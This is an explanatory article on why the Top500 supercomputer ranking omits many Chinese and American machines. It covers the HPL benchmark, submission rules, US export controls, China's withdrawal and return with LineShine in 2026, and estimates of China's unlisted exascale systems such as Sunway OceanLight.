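# How public supercomputer rankings undercount Chinese and American computing power

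## What does the Top500 measure, and how does a machine get onto it?

The Top500 is a public, worldwide ranking of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners have submitted a result. A supercomputer is a machine in which thousands of processors work together on one problem, such as forecasting the weather or simulating how a nuclear warhead ages. The list has appeared every June and November since 1993, and it ranks machines by their performance on a single test called High Performance Linpack (HPL).

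Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier founded the list at the University of Mannheim in Germany. It began as a one-time exercise for a small conference and continued because a second edition later that year showed how useful the comparison was, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Entry is voluntary, which makes the list an unreliable measure of national strength, though governments and journalists now often read it as one. It omits most of the largest machines that China has built since about 2019, American intelligence and defence systems, and nearly all the clusters on which companies train and run AI. In June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place, while older Chinese machines of the same class stayed off the list.

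### The test

HPL measures how long a supercomputer takes to solve a system of millions of linear equations in millions of unknowns, with every unknown appearing in every equation. The problem is a much larger version of the two equations in two unknowns that pupils solve at school. It is written Ax = b, where A is an n × n table of known numbers, b is a column of n known numbers, and x is the column of n unknowns.

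The program fills A and b with random numbers, then splits A into two triangular tables, one with zeros above the diagonal and one with zeros below. It does this by the schoolbook method of subtracting one equation from another until unknowns drop out. As it goes, it reorders the equations so that it always divides by the largest number available, which stops rounding errors from growing. It then uses the two triangles to work out the unknowns one after another by substitution. The splitting takes about (2/3)n³ additions and multiplications and the substitution only about n², so nearly all the time goes on the splitting. Finally, the program puts its answer back into the equations and checks that the leftover error is no bigger than ordinary rounding would produce. The score is the number of operations divided by the time taken.

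SCC23's *HPL rules and validation* includes sample output from a small run with n = 102,144, a table of 10.4 billion numbers that takes up about 83 gigabytes. Solving it takes about two thirds of n³ operations, or roughly 7.1 × 10^14. The run took 514.92 seconds, so the machine did 1.38 trillion operations a second, and LineShine is about 1.6 million times faster.

Owners choose n, and a large n improves their result. Doubling it multiplies the data by four and the arithmetic by eight, so the processors spend more of their time calculating and less waiting for data. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests a problem that fills about 80% of the memory. HPL therefore runs unusually close to the limit of the hardware, and TOP500 itself acknowledges that no realistic application gets closer. A companion test, HPCG, behaves more like many simulation programs, in which processors are often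 idle while data arrives. LineShine leads that ranking as well, at 22 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), which is 1% of its HPL speed.

### Speed reached and speed on paper

Each entry lists two speeds. Rmax is the speed the machine reached on HPL, and it alone determines the rank. Rpeak is the theoretical speed, calculated by assuming that every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle.

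LineShine's Rpeak is easy to calculate from its hardware specifications. Each processor has 304 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles a second, and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood worked out in *ISC'26 recap* (2026) that each core can do 128 operations per cycle. That gives 60.3 trillion operations a second per processor. The machine has 13,789,440 cores, or 45,360 processors, so its Rpeak is 2.736 exaflops (EF, 10^18 operations per second). On HPL, LineShine reached 2.198 EF, about 80% of that. The rest was lost while processors moved data or waited for one another.

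The five leading machines are the only ones on the list that reach an exaflop. Their speeds, from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), did not change in November:

| Rank | Machine | Country | Rmax (EF, FP64) | Rpeak (EF, FP64) | Rmax / Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
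| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |

El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak speed of the top two. The organisers have resisted advice to rank by peak speed. TOP500 explains that many new machines have been too unstable to finish an HPL run, so a score at least proves that the machine works. The spread in the last column also matters when estimating where a machine that never entered would rank. An outsider who knows only the hardware can roughly calculate Rpeak, but among these five machines Rmax is anywhere from a fifth to a half lower.

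### Why the rank says little about AI

The "FP64" in the table is the 64-bit number format that HPL requires. It carries about 16 significant digits, which matters because small errors can accumulate over the millions of steps of a physics simulation. AI models tolerate much less precise numbers, and their developers mostly use 16-bit formats or smaller. AI chips have special circuits for these formats and run many times faster with them, so a speed in exaflops means little unless the format is known.

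Two machines in the top ten show how much the gap between computers can depend on the number format. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses Nvidia's H100 AI chips, is seventh at 561.2 petaflops in FP64. That is 27% ahead of Japan's Fugaku, which has only general-purpose processors and is ninth at 442.0. In 8-bit arithmetic, Eagle's theoretical peak is nearly seven times Fugaku's. Eagle's core count corresponds to 14,400 H100s, which at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second each come to some 29 exaflops. Fugaku's processors speed up only in proportion as the numbers shrink, eightfold from 64 bits to 8, which takes its peak to about 4.3 exaflops. Real AI work would fall short of both peaks.

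HPL-MxP, a variant of HPL, lets machines do most of the work in low precision and then correct the answer. In TOP500's June results for this test, El Capitan led with 16.7 EF, followed by Aurora with 11.6 and Frontier with 11.4. LineShine came fourth with 7.92, although it is more than twice as fast as Aurora on ordinary HPL. LineShine has no separate AI chips, and Lockwood notes that its processors have hardware for 16-bit arithmetic but none for 8-bit. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026), experts cautioned that first place on the TOP500 did not give China the fastest computer for AI. HPL-MxP is only a rough guide to AI performance, since it solves equations and does not train a model.

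### How a result gets in

An owner or manufacturer runs the HPL benchmark and fills in a form on the list's website with the machine's maker and model, site, year of installation, field of use, processors and memory (TOP500, 2026). For the November edition, they must submit the form by 24 October, and the machine must be installed by 1 November.

The score assumes a fixed number of operations, so the rules ban Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in fewer steps and would credit a machine with arithmetic it never did. Owners also may not calculate in lower precision and refine the result afterwards, as in HPL-MxP, or imitate 64-bit arithmetic with integers. The organisers exclude machines assembled mainly to score well, and they cap how much of a manufacturer's total may come from machines on its own premises.

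Checking is lighter. The organisers compare different sources, ask to be put in direct contact with a random sample of the sites listed, and reserve the right to verify any result. TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* acknowledges that "errors are bound to exist". These checks guard against false or inflated entries, but they would not find a machine that nobody had submitted. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who has long helped to compile the list, told *New Scientist* in 2022 that he "can't force" owners to send in a result and that without one a machine is not listed, as quoted in Slashdot's *Are the World's Most Powerful Supercomputers Operating In Secret?*.

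Meuer's family managed the list from his death in 2014 until June 2026, when they passed it to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists, at the ISC supercomputing conference. ISC High Performance's *ISC 2026 Concludes with Record Attendees and TOP500 Moves to ACM* (2026) describes a steering committee that includes Dongarra, Strohmaier and the chair of SIGHPC, the ACM's group for high-performance computing. A new technical committee took over production starting with the November edition. Lockwood points out that nobody on the new governing body represents China. Nothing in the announcement suggested that entry would stop being voluntary.

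### The November 2026 list

The 68th edition came out on 16 November 2026 with the same top ten as in June. Only 27 machines were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number on record by a wide margin. The 500 machines together reached 19.57 EF in FP64, up 4.4% in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The top five account for 38% of that total.

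The United States had 163 machines on the list and China had 18, which put China seventh by number of machines, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). China's share is larger when measured by speed, since LineShine alone supplies 11% of the total. Neither measure covers much commercial AI. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the organisers, who think growth has moved to the "AI factories" of a few large American companies, and most of that hardware never enters the ranking.

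### Why a machine may be missing

The simplest reason for a machine's absence is that it is too slow. The November list required 2.857 petaflops, up from 2.662 in June. The threshold rises with every edition, so a machine can drop off the list without any change to its own performance. The machine in last place in June had been 476th six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The rising threshold may explain an unusual fall in the Chinese count. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) put China at 30 machines in June, and by November the count had fallen by a net 12. Only 27 machines in total left the list in that time. If the two counts used the same definitions, close to half of the departures were Chinese, and most of those were probably old machines near the bottom. The fall is not good evidence that China switched off large amounts of computing power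 or became more secretive.

Other owners could enter but see no point in it. A good HPL run takes a machine away from its users. HPCwire (2013) reported that, with China's Tianhe-2 about to appear, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee chose to keep its Titan machine on scientific work instead of spending a week on a new run. Titan kept its old score, but some owners run HPL while testing a new machine and never submit the result, according to The Next Platform (2025).

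The best-known refusal to enter the list involved Blue Waters, a machine that the University of Illinois opened to scientists in 2013 with money from the National Science Foundation. The machine was not secret, but William Kramer, who helped direct the project, announced in *Top problems with the TOP500* (Kramer, 2012) that, with the foundation's approval, it would not enter "this fall or any other time". Kramer complained that the list rewards spending on raw arithmetic. He estimated that the same money could have bought three or four times the peak speed if Blue Waters had consisted entirely of graphics chips, with very little memory or storage. It would then have topped the list for quite a while, but many scientists would have struggled to use it.

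Blue Waters did run the Top500's test, because the contract with its manufacturer required it. According to the slides for *Is There a Life After the Top500?* (Kramer, 2012), the team knew exactly where the machine would have ranked but declined to say. *"Blue Waters" Supercomputer Lucky to be Alive* (Dice, 2013) put it third in the world, just ahead of Japan's K Computer, based on a speed of 11.6 petaflops. That rank was probably too high, since 11.6 looks like a peak figure and the list ranks machines by Rmax, the speed they reach on the test. Still, a machine of about that rank, at a public university, was absent from the list only because its owners disliked the test. *Blue Waters Opts Out of TOP500* (Trader, 2012) called it the first open science system to opt out in this way.

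Secrecy is the most obvious reason for a machine to be missing from the Top500, and the hardest to measure. Simon McIntosh-Smith of the University of Bristol told *New Scientist*, in an article excerpted on Slashdot, that some American security agencies have machines that would put them at the top of the list. This is an informed opinion, but McIntosh-Smith did not name a machine or give a speed.

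The remaining owners would like to enter but lack permission or fear the consequences. Their machines may not be secret, and users may publish papers about them. LineShine was almost such a case. Lockwood heard at the June conference that its designers had to fight Chinese officials for permission to submit their score, after years in which Chinese centres on the list had also come under American export restrictions.

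## Why did China's largest machines stay off the list, and why did one appear in 2026?

The United States began restricting Chinese supercomputing centres in February 2015, when Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou had led the Top500 for almost two years. The Commerce Department put the machine's designers and host on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It added more Chinese supercomputing organisations in June 2019 and April 2021. The table lists the organisations named in each of the three notices and the state of China's largest machines at the time.

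| Notice | Centres and machine builders | Chip designers | China's flagships |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT); national supercomputing centres in Guangzhou, Changsha and Tianjin | None separately | Tianhe-2 first on the list |
| June 2019 | Sugon; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Hygon and two affiliates in Chengdu | Sunway TaihuLight third, Tianhe-2A fourth |
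| April 2021 | National supercomputing centres in Wuxi, Shenzhen, Jinan and Zhengzhou | Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | Two exascale machines ran HPL in March; neither entered |

The department gave military reasons each time. In 2015 it said it believed NUDT's Tianhe machines were used for work on nuclear explosives. In 2019 it pointed out that Sugon, a manufacturer, had acknowledged having military customers and that the Wuxi institute belonged to the army. In its 2021 notice, it cited supercomputers for military users and weapons programmes.

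China kept entering machines after the first round of chip restrictions. In June 2016 it entered TaihuLight, which runs entirely on Chinese processors, and it took first place. NUDT, which could no longer get Intel's best chips, replaced the Intel accelerators in Tianhe-2 with its own Matrix-2000, as CDRinfo described in its report on the November 2018 list. The rebuilt machine, Tianhe-2A, entered at 61.4 petaflops, up from 33.9. Elektroniktidningen (2025), a Swedish electronics magazine, also notes that China topped the list while a ban was in force.

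In 2015 Washington cut off the supply of American processors, but China could replace them with its own. In 2019 and 2021 Washington targeted the firms that designed those Chinese processors. In late 2021 The Next Platform listed a lack of chip factories among China's main weaknesses, since most of that capacity was abroad. Publicizing a Chinese chip had therefore become risky, because it might lead Washington to the foreign factory that made it.

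An American export rule of October 2022 covers any supercomputer in China with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet, about half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. American suppliers, and many foreign ones that use American tools, need a licence for parts that they know will go into such a machine. The Commerce Department has to name an organisation before Entity List restrictions apply to it, but the 2022 rule applies based on the machine's speed and size alone. The Top500 publishes the theoretical peak of every machine entered. TaihuLight, at 125 petaflops, is over the threshold, and Tianhe-2A is just over it. An owner who submitted a more powerful machine would reveal most of the evidence that the rule applies. The rule came too late to explain why owners held back their machines in 2021, but it gave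 them a good reason to continue.

### Which year did China withdraw?

Published accounts give at least four different years, and the American measures suggest a fifth. Most of the disagreement disappears when the flagships and the ordinary machines are dated separately.

The absence of China's largest machines is better dated from 2018, when the rebuilt Tianhe-2A posted the last new Chinese flagship score before LineShine. Lockwood dates it from 2016, as did James Lin, vice director of the high-performance computing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who said at the June 2026 conference that LineShine had ended a ten-year gap. TaihuLight, which joined the list in 2016, was the last wholly new Chinese machine to reach the top ten before LineShine.

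China was still submitting machines to the list in 2019, and its count reached an all-time high that November. The argument that it stopped that year is based on the second round of blacklisting, but the notice for that round came out in June, five months before the high.

According to *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, from Tom's Hardware, China began holding back its fastest systems around 2021. The first flagship results it is known to have withheld are from that year. The Next Platform reported that two exascale machines, covered in the next section, had passed an exaflop on HPL in March 2021. Neither appeared on the June or November list that year.

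The year 2022 comes from a single anonymous source, a Chinese scientist involved in the work who was not authorized to speak to the press. The scientist said that the supply of data to the Top500 had "halted indefinitely", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. This may well be right about research institutions, which the scientist was describing, but it does not hold for everyone in China.

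That leaves 2023, which TechSpot (2026) gives and the Reuters report in The Express Tribune implies by calling LineShine the country's first listing in three years. The lists support that date if machines of any kind are counted. A Lenovo system whose specifications match the one at Lin's university entered in November 2021, seven months after the third round of blacklisting, and its owners improved its score the following year. The carmaker Geely has a 3.54-petaflop machine that TOP500 dates to 2023. TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind* reported that in November 2024 China added no new machine for the second list in a row. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* reported a lack of new Chinese entries in June 2025.

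China's flagships stopped appearing in 2018 and its other new machines in 2023. That five-year gap is hard to explain if Beijing simply ordered the country off the list. The late entries seem to have come from Lenovo, a Chinese manufacturer with a large business abroad, and manufacturers may submit results for machines they have sold. ServeTheHome's *Arm CPUs Take Number 1 in Latest Top500 List with Chinese LineShine* calls LineShine the first Chinese system in quite some time that did not come from Lenovo. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) observed that China was not submitting domestic systems while Lenovo was still submitting ones outside the country. Lenovo probably kept submitting out of commercial habit for a few years after the state laboratories withdrew. Its machines were also too small to pose a threat. Geely's, for example, has a theoretical peak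 of 4.06 petaflops, about a twenty-fifth of the 2022 threshold.

### How the count fell from 228 to 18

Chinese owners left their old machines on the list. TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A still ranked 15th and 24th in November 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*. A 4.33-petaflop prototype that Sugon built with Hygon processors ranked 326th in June 2026, seven years after both companies were added to the US Entity List.

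China entered fewer new machines. The speed needed for 500th place was 1.14 petaflops in November 2019 (TOP500, 2019) and is now two and a half times that, so if a country enters nothing new, its machines drop off the list, slowest first.

| Edition | Chinese machines |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | 228 |
| June 2023 | 134 |
| November 2023 | 104 |
| June 2024 | 80 |
| November 2024 | 63 |
| June 2025 | 47 |
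| November 2025 | 40 |
| June 2026 | 30 |
| November 2026 | 18 |

Some of these figures differ by one between sources. For example, TOP500's 2019 press release gives 227 Chinese machines, while its summary of the same list gives China's share as 45.6% of the 500, or 228.

ZZ6 shows how a machine can fall off the list while its score stays the same. It is a Lenovo cluster from 2020 that belongs to a Chinese company listed only as "Service Provider T". According to TOP500's *ZZ6*, it ranked 365th in June 2024, 408th that November, 451st in June 2025 and 477th in November 2025, each time with a score of 2.65 petaflops. In June 2026 the threshold reached 2.662 petaflops, and ZZ6 missed it by less than half a percent. It may still be running, but the list doesn't show whether it is.

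The losses came quickly because so many Chinese entries were small clusters of this type and similar age, which service providers had entered in bulk. In November 2023, 48 new systems joined the list by ServeTheHome's count, so 48 old ones dropped off. China's total fell by 30 in that edition, from 134 to 104, according to insideHPC's *A New Day for the TOP500* (2023), so more than 60% of the machines that dropped off were Chinese.

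In *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions*, Hsiao links the fall in China's listed machines after June 2023 to the blacklisting of Inspur that March. Inspur was a major supplier, with 65 machines on the list in November 2019. Its blacklisting may have discouraged new entries, but it could not remove old ones, and the decline was already well under way. China lost an average of 13 places on the list per edition between November 2019 and June 2023, and has lost an average of 17 since. Hsiao also infers a sharp downturn in China's supercomputing capabilities from these numbers, but they only reflect the age of its listed machines.

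China's rank by number of machines on the list was misleading in both 2022 and 2026. In mid-2022 China still had more machines on the list than any other country, although it had stopped reporting its best ones. By November 2026 it had the fastest machine in the world but ranked seventh by count. The count will probably keep falling whatever Beijing decides about its flagships. If the list's entry threshold keeps rising by 7.3% every six months, as it did between June and November 2026, the Geely and Shanghai Jiao Tong machines will both drop off in November 2028. At that rate TaihuLight, at 93 petaflops, would qualify for another quarter of a century, so it will stay on the list until it is shut down.

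### Who said no, and why

The best-supported explanation for the absence of China's largest machines is that Chinese officials would not let the laboratories submit results. According to Tom's Hardware, Jack Dongarra, the list's long-time co-compiler, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to. Dongarra knows these researchers and visits their centres, and the anonymous scientist's account from 2022 is consistent with this. The evidence is still second-hand, and no written order is known. When the South China Morning Post asked the Ministry of Science and Technology, which oversees supercomputing research, the ministry did not immediately respond. The laboratories do seem to have had results to submit. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* includes China's national laboratories among the owners who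 boycott the list even if they run the test while breaking in a new machine.

A refusal of permission is not a motive, however, and on the motive the evidence is thinner.

Fear of further sanctions is the best-supported explanation. The anonymous scientist blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. Dongarra's contacts similarly said the aim was to avoid American attention, not to hide any weakness. At the June 2026 conference, Lin showed a slide that matched Chinese entries on the Top500 with Chinese institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood, who was in the audience, thought Lin was saying what everyone had been thinking for a decade, that Washington was using the ranking as a list of targets.

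The matches are real, but Lockwood goes too far in writing that any Chinese centre that appeared on the list lost access to American processors. China had 228 machines on the list in November 2019, and the three notices name only 16 organisations. Lin's own university is not among them. The organisations named built and hosted the country's most famous computers, so officials would hardly have needed the Top500 to find them. Lin's slide is therefore weak evidence of how the Commerce Department chose its targets, but better evidence of what Chinese researchers believe about that choice. That belief would be enough to stop them from disclosing their machines.

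The third round of US blacklisting, in April 2021, probably came too late to explain why China kept its two exascale machines off the list. The machines ran HPL in March. The Next Platform's contact at a Chinese facility was already complaining in April that so much engineering would go unrecognised abroad, and the publication concluded that the decision to say nothing had been made early, perhaps before the runs. The 2019 blacklisting, or the expectation of another, could have prompted that decision. Silence did not protect the Wuxi centre or the chip designers, which Washington blacklisted within weeks of the unpublished results.

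China also publishes its own Top 100 ranking, and its handling of names fits the fear of sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* describes a leading machine from 2023 with an HPL score of 487.94 petaflops, which would rank eighth in the world today. Data Center Dynamics notes that the ranking leaves some systems unnamed and identifies a host only as a network company. In these cases the compilers published the speed but withheld the name required for an Entity List entry. They left out the exascale machines altogether, and Tom's Hardware guesses that they did so to avoid provoking more restrictions.

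A narrower form of the same fear is that a listing would draw attention to the chip supply. A Top500 entry has to identify the processor, which leads people to ask who made it. Nobody involved has given this as the reason for staying off the list. The evidence is that LineShine's designers told the conference a great deal about their processor but not which factory made it or by what process. Lockwood suspects that some part of the manufacture or assembly may depend on foreign plants. If so, Washington could still cut off access to them.

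Military use is the weakest of the usual explanations, although the Commerce Department cites it as the reason for its restrictions. NUDT, a military university, entered Tianhe-2, which led the list for three years. The United States also enters machines that do classified nuclear weapons work, such as Sierra, which ranked second in 2019. An HPL score measures how fast a computer solves equations, so publishing it does not reveal who uses the machine or for what. Military work might make officials more cautious about particular machines, but it cannot explain a policy change around 2019, because the military links were much older.

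The Next Platform also asked the heads of supercomputing at national laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe, who found the silence baffling and agreed that it was political. Some of the site's sources suspected that China did not want to take first place only to lose it almost at once to the American machine Frontier, which everyone expected on the November 2021 list. Frontier did not arrive until mid-2022, so China would have led for two editions. Another suggestion was that China could weaken the ranking by leaving it, since a world ranking means less without its main challenger. Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* quotes Dongarra, who partly concedes this by saying that the missing machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys". But the absence would have this effect whatever its cause, and no Chinese source has described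 it as the aim.

### How LineShine came to be submitted

LineShine was publicly known before it reached the list. The Shenzhen centre had presented it at a conference in April 2026, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade, and technical papers by its users were already circulating. The submission added an official speed. Addison Snell, who runs the analyst firm Intersect360 Research, told Reuters that the disclosure was a surprise, though the performance was not, as Tom's Hardware reports.

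The usual explanation for LineShine's appearance on the list is that its designers built it without government funding and so felt free to submit it. Lockwood has this third-hand, from a *New York Times* report of what Dongarra heard on a visit to China. Lockwood adds that nobody at the June conference mentioned who had paid for a machine that must have cost hundreds of millions.

The claim that LineShine received "no government funding" is hard to believe if taken literally. The machine is in a national supercomputing centre, and Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) credits the design to a team led by Lu Yutong, a professor at the state university. Perhaps the claim means that a city or a company paid for it, rather than the central government's supercomputing programme. The Top500 entry lists a limited company, Shenzhen Cloud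 Computing Center, as the builder. If the ban on submitting applied only to centrally funded machines, a machine without central funds would have been exempt. That would explain why LineShine could appear on the list, but nobody has confirmed it.

The other part of the account, the fight with officials, is hearsay. Lockwood calls it "the story I heard" and names no source. It is also somewhat at odds with the first part, because designers who were free to submit would have had nobody to fight. Both can be true if the designers won the fight by citing the funding. Either way, in both stories the researchers took the initiative, not Beijing. Lockwood also distinguishes between the two, warning that Lu and Lin may speak for Chinese supercomputing without speaking for the government.

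There is better evidence for why the submission carried less risk than it would have in 2021. The US had already imposed the most obvious punishment by putting the Shenzhen centre on the Entity List in April 2021. The processor, network and operating system are all Chinese designs, and Tom's Hardware argues that Washington has no supplies to cut off from a machine without Western parts. The exception is the unnamed factory that made the chips, which Washington could still target. TaihuLight appeared in much the same circumstances in 2016, using only Chinese processors, sixteen months after the first round of sanctions. Both times, the builders had reason to show what they could make despite the ban.

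They also plainly wanted the recognition. Lu went to Hamburg to collect the award and said the machine was open to international collaborators, and Lockwood met a researcher from outside China who was already using it. Lu's side said openly that they had submitted 14 papers based on work on LineShine for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing, and three of the papers were finalists. Lin told the conference that the entry was good for everyone: China got credit, the Top500 got its credibility back, and the US Department of Energy would get more money once Washington panicked.

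On the evidence so far, officials made an exception for LineShine and left the rule in place for China's other large machines. LineShine kept first place in November 2026, and TOP500 (2026) reported no other big system from China. The older exascale machines could have joined it without new engineering, since they had HPL results from March 2021, according to The Next Platform. The November list therefore doesn't support Tom's Hardware's description of LineShine's submission as "a deliberate change of posture" by China.

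## What is known about China's unlisted exascale machines, and how was it found out?

The first report that China had passed an exaflop came from an anonymous source. In October 2021 The Next Platform wrote that two Chinese machines had each reached about 1.05 exaflops on the HPL benchmark, out of a theoretical peak of 1.3 exaflops, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. A few weeks later David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, told the SC21 supercomputing conference that one of the two was faster than that and that a third machine was running late. Most estimates still in use date from those weeks.

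| Machine | Builder | Processor | Peak reported in 2021 (EF, FP64) | HPL reported in 2021 (EF, FP64) | State in late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway OceanLight | NRCPC | SW26010-Pro | 1.3 | 1.05 | Running since March |
| Tianhe-3 | NUDT | MT-3000 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Complete since October |
| Unnamed | Sugon | Hygon | 2 (planned) | None | Due in 2022, delayed |

The HPL scores are still hearsay. The Next Platform never named its source, and Kahaner said that word of Tianhe-3's first run had arrived only two days before the talk. Dongarra contradicted both in 2023 when he said that the machines "have not run the benchmarks", as Ling reports in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. Dongarra may have meant only that no results had reached the Top500.

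The theoretical peaks are easier to check. Scientists who use these machines usually describe them in their papers, especially when competing for the Gordon Bell Prize. These papers give the number of nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) and often the number of cores and the clock speed of each chip. Multiplying these gives Rpeak, and multiplying Rpeak by a plausible HPL efficiency gives a rough Rmax.

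### OceanLight

Sunway OceanLight, which Chinese scientists usually call the new Sunway, is the best documented of the three. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC) built both it and TaihuLight. Its processor, the SW26010-Pro, has six groups of cores, each with 64 compute cores and one management core that hands out the work, for a total of 390 cores, 384 of them compute cores. The chip's makers showed it at the SC23 conference in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's secretive Sunway Pro CPU quadruples performance over its predecessor*.

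Each compute core handles 512 bits at a time, or eight FP64 numbers. It can multiply and add in one step, which counts as two operations, so it does 16 operations per cycle. Lockwood lists the clock speed as 2.25 GHz. The peak speed of the chip is therefore

384 cores × 16 operations × 2.25 billion cycles = 13.824 trillion operations a second.

*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), a combustion paper by users of the machine, gives exactly this figure. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* gives 14.03 teraflops. Counting the six management cores at the same rate would give 14.04, which probably explains the difference.

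The best source for the number of chips is *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which reports running a single program on 107,520 processors with a total of 41,932,800 cores. The two numbers match exactly at 390 cores per chip. With 107,520 chips at 13.824 teraflops each, the machine's peak is 1.49 exaflops.

Other papers give slightly different chip counts. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) gives "over 100,000" and the combustion paper gives 102,400, while *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again gives 107,520, with a peak of 1.5 EF. If OceanLight has 1,024 nodes per cabinet, as TaihuLight does, 102,400 is exactly 100 cabinets and 107,520 is 105. The lower count would reduce the peak by only 5%. The Next Platform's article also gives 107,250 at one point, which is almost certainly 107,520 with two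 digits swapped, but Lockwood's notes now list it as a separate estimate.

According to TOP500's *China spills details on exascale prototypes*, China's exascale programme asked for at least 10 petabytes of memory and a peak speed of one exaflop, but set no HPL target. The memory requirement favours the higher node count, because at 96 gigabytes per node, 107,520 nodes have 10.3 petabytes and 102,400 have only 9.8.

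The 2021 reports most likely put the peak at 1.3 EF because the HPL run used only part of the machine. An early AI training run, BaGuaLu, used 96,000 chips, whose combined peak is 1.33 EF. If the HPL run was about that size, 1.05 EF would be 79% of peak, a normal efficiency. Alternatively, the whole machine may have scored 1.05 EF, and the 1.3 EF figure may be wrong. The efficiency would then be 71%, which is also believable. Early in 2021, The Next Platform described a paper in which Sunway's designers expected about 70% on HPL from a smaller version with a peak of 1 EF. A slower clock could also explain the lower peak figure, but the chips would have to run at 1.97 GHz, and no source gives that speed.

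A full-machine HPL score of 1.05 to 1.2 EF fits all of this. At TaihuLight's efficiency of 74.2%, the score would be 1.10 EF. The Next Platform has guessed that OceanLight might grow to 120 or 160 cabinets, with a peak of 1.72 or 2.3 EF, but called these numbers hunches. Han and colleagues still gave the old size in 2026.

OceanLight's location is unsettled. The first report put it at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers*. Nearly all of the Liu team have an address there, but that is weak evidence because scientists can use a supercomputer from anywhere. Lockwood lists OceanLight as "maybe" in Qingdao. An anonymous reader's comment under a September 2021 article in The Next Platform also places a Sunway machine of about 1.05 EF in Qingdao and says it had been running since March. The speed and month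 are correct.

### Exaflops in different formats

The paper by Liu and colleagues won the Gordon Bell Prize, and its results have caused much confusion about how fast OceanLight is. The team simulated random quantum circuits, in which a quantum computer applies a random series of operations to its quantum bits (qubits). Google had used this task in 2019 to argue that its Sycamore chip could do in 200 seconds what would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. The team simulated the Sycamore circuit and a larger one on a 10 × 10 grid of qubits.

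| Circuit | Number format | Speed | Share of peak in that format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 qubits | 32-bit | 1.2 EF | 80% |
| 10 × 10 qubits | Mixed 32-bit and 16-bit | 4.4 EF | 75% |
| Sycamore | 32-bit | 0.060 EF | 4% |
| Sycamore | Mixed 32-bit and 16-bit | 0.102 EF | 1.7% |

The four speeds look reliable. The team counted only the arithmetic that the problem needed, and the processor's counters recorded 10 to 20% more. But none of the four is an FP64 speed, so they can't be compared with Top500 scores.

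OceanLight's reported speeds of 1.05 EF in FP64 and 1.2 EF in the easier 32-bit format are compatible, though Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* cited the small gap between them as a reason to doubt the HPL scores of both OceanLight and Tianhe-3. The paper's table lists the same peak, 1.5 EF, for both formats, so the shorter one apparently brought no extra speed on this chip. A later specification in Lockwood's notes doubles the 32-bit rate, but the two speeds would still be compatible, because real programs generally reach a smaller share of peak than HPL does. Tom's Hardware also mistook 1.2 EF for the speed of the Sycamore simulation, which ran at a twentieth of that.

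The 10 × 10 run is mild evidence for the HPL claim. Most of its work was multiplying large matrices, as in HPL, but its parts exchanged little data. If it reached 80% of peak, HPL would probably reach somewhat less, because HPL moves more data between nodes. The 1.22 EF that The Next Platform later gave for OceanLight is 81% of the 1.5 EF peak, so it looks a little high.

Comparing speeds measured in different number formats can make a machine's lead look larger than it was. In late 2021 Japan's Fugaku led the Top500 with 0.442 EF, so setting OceanLight's 4.4 EF beside that figure would make the Chinese machine look ten times as fast. The combustion paper lists Fugaku's peaks as 0.537 EF in FP64 and 2.1 EF in 16-bit, and OceanLight's as 1.49 EF and 5.9 EF. OceanLight's peak was therefore about 2.8 times Fugaku's in either format.

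*BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) reported training a model of 14.5 trillion parameters at over 1 EF, but this does not confirm that OceanLight passed an exaflop, because the training used mixed precision. The 96,000 chips have a 16-bit peak of 5.3 EF, so 1 EF would be about a fifth of what the hardware could do. The Next Platform had presumed that the run used 32-bit numbers.

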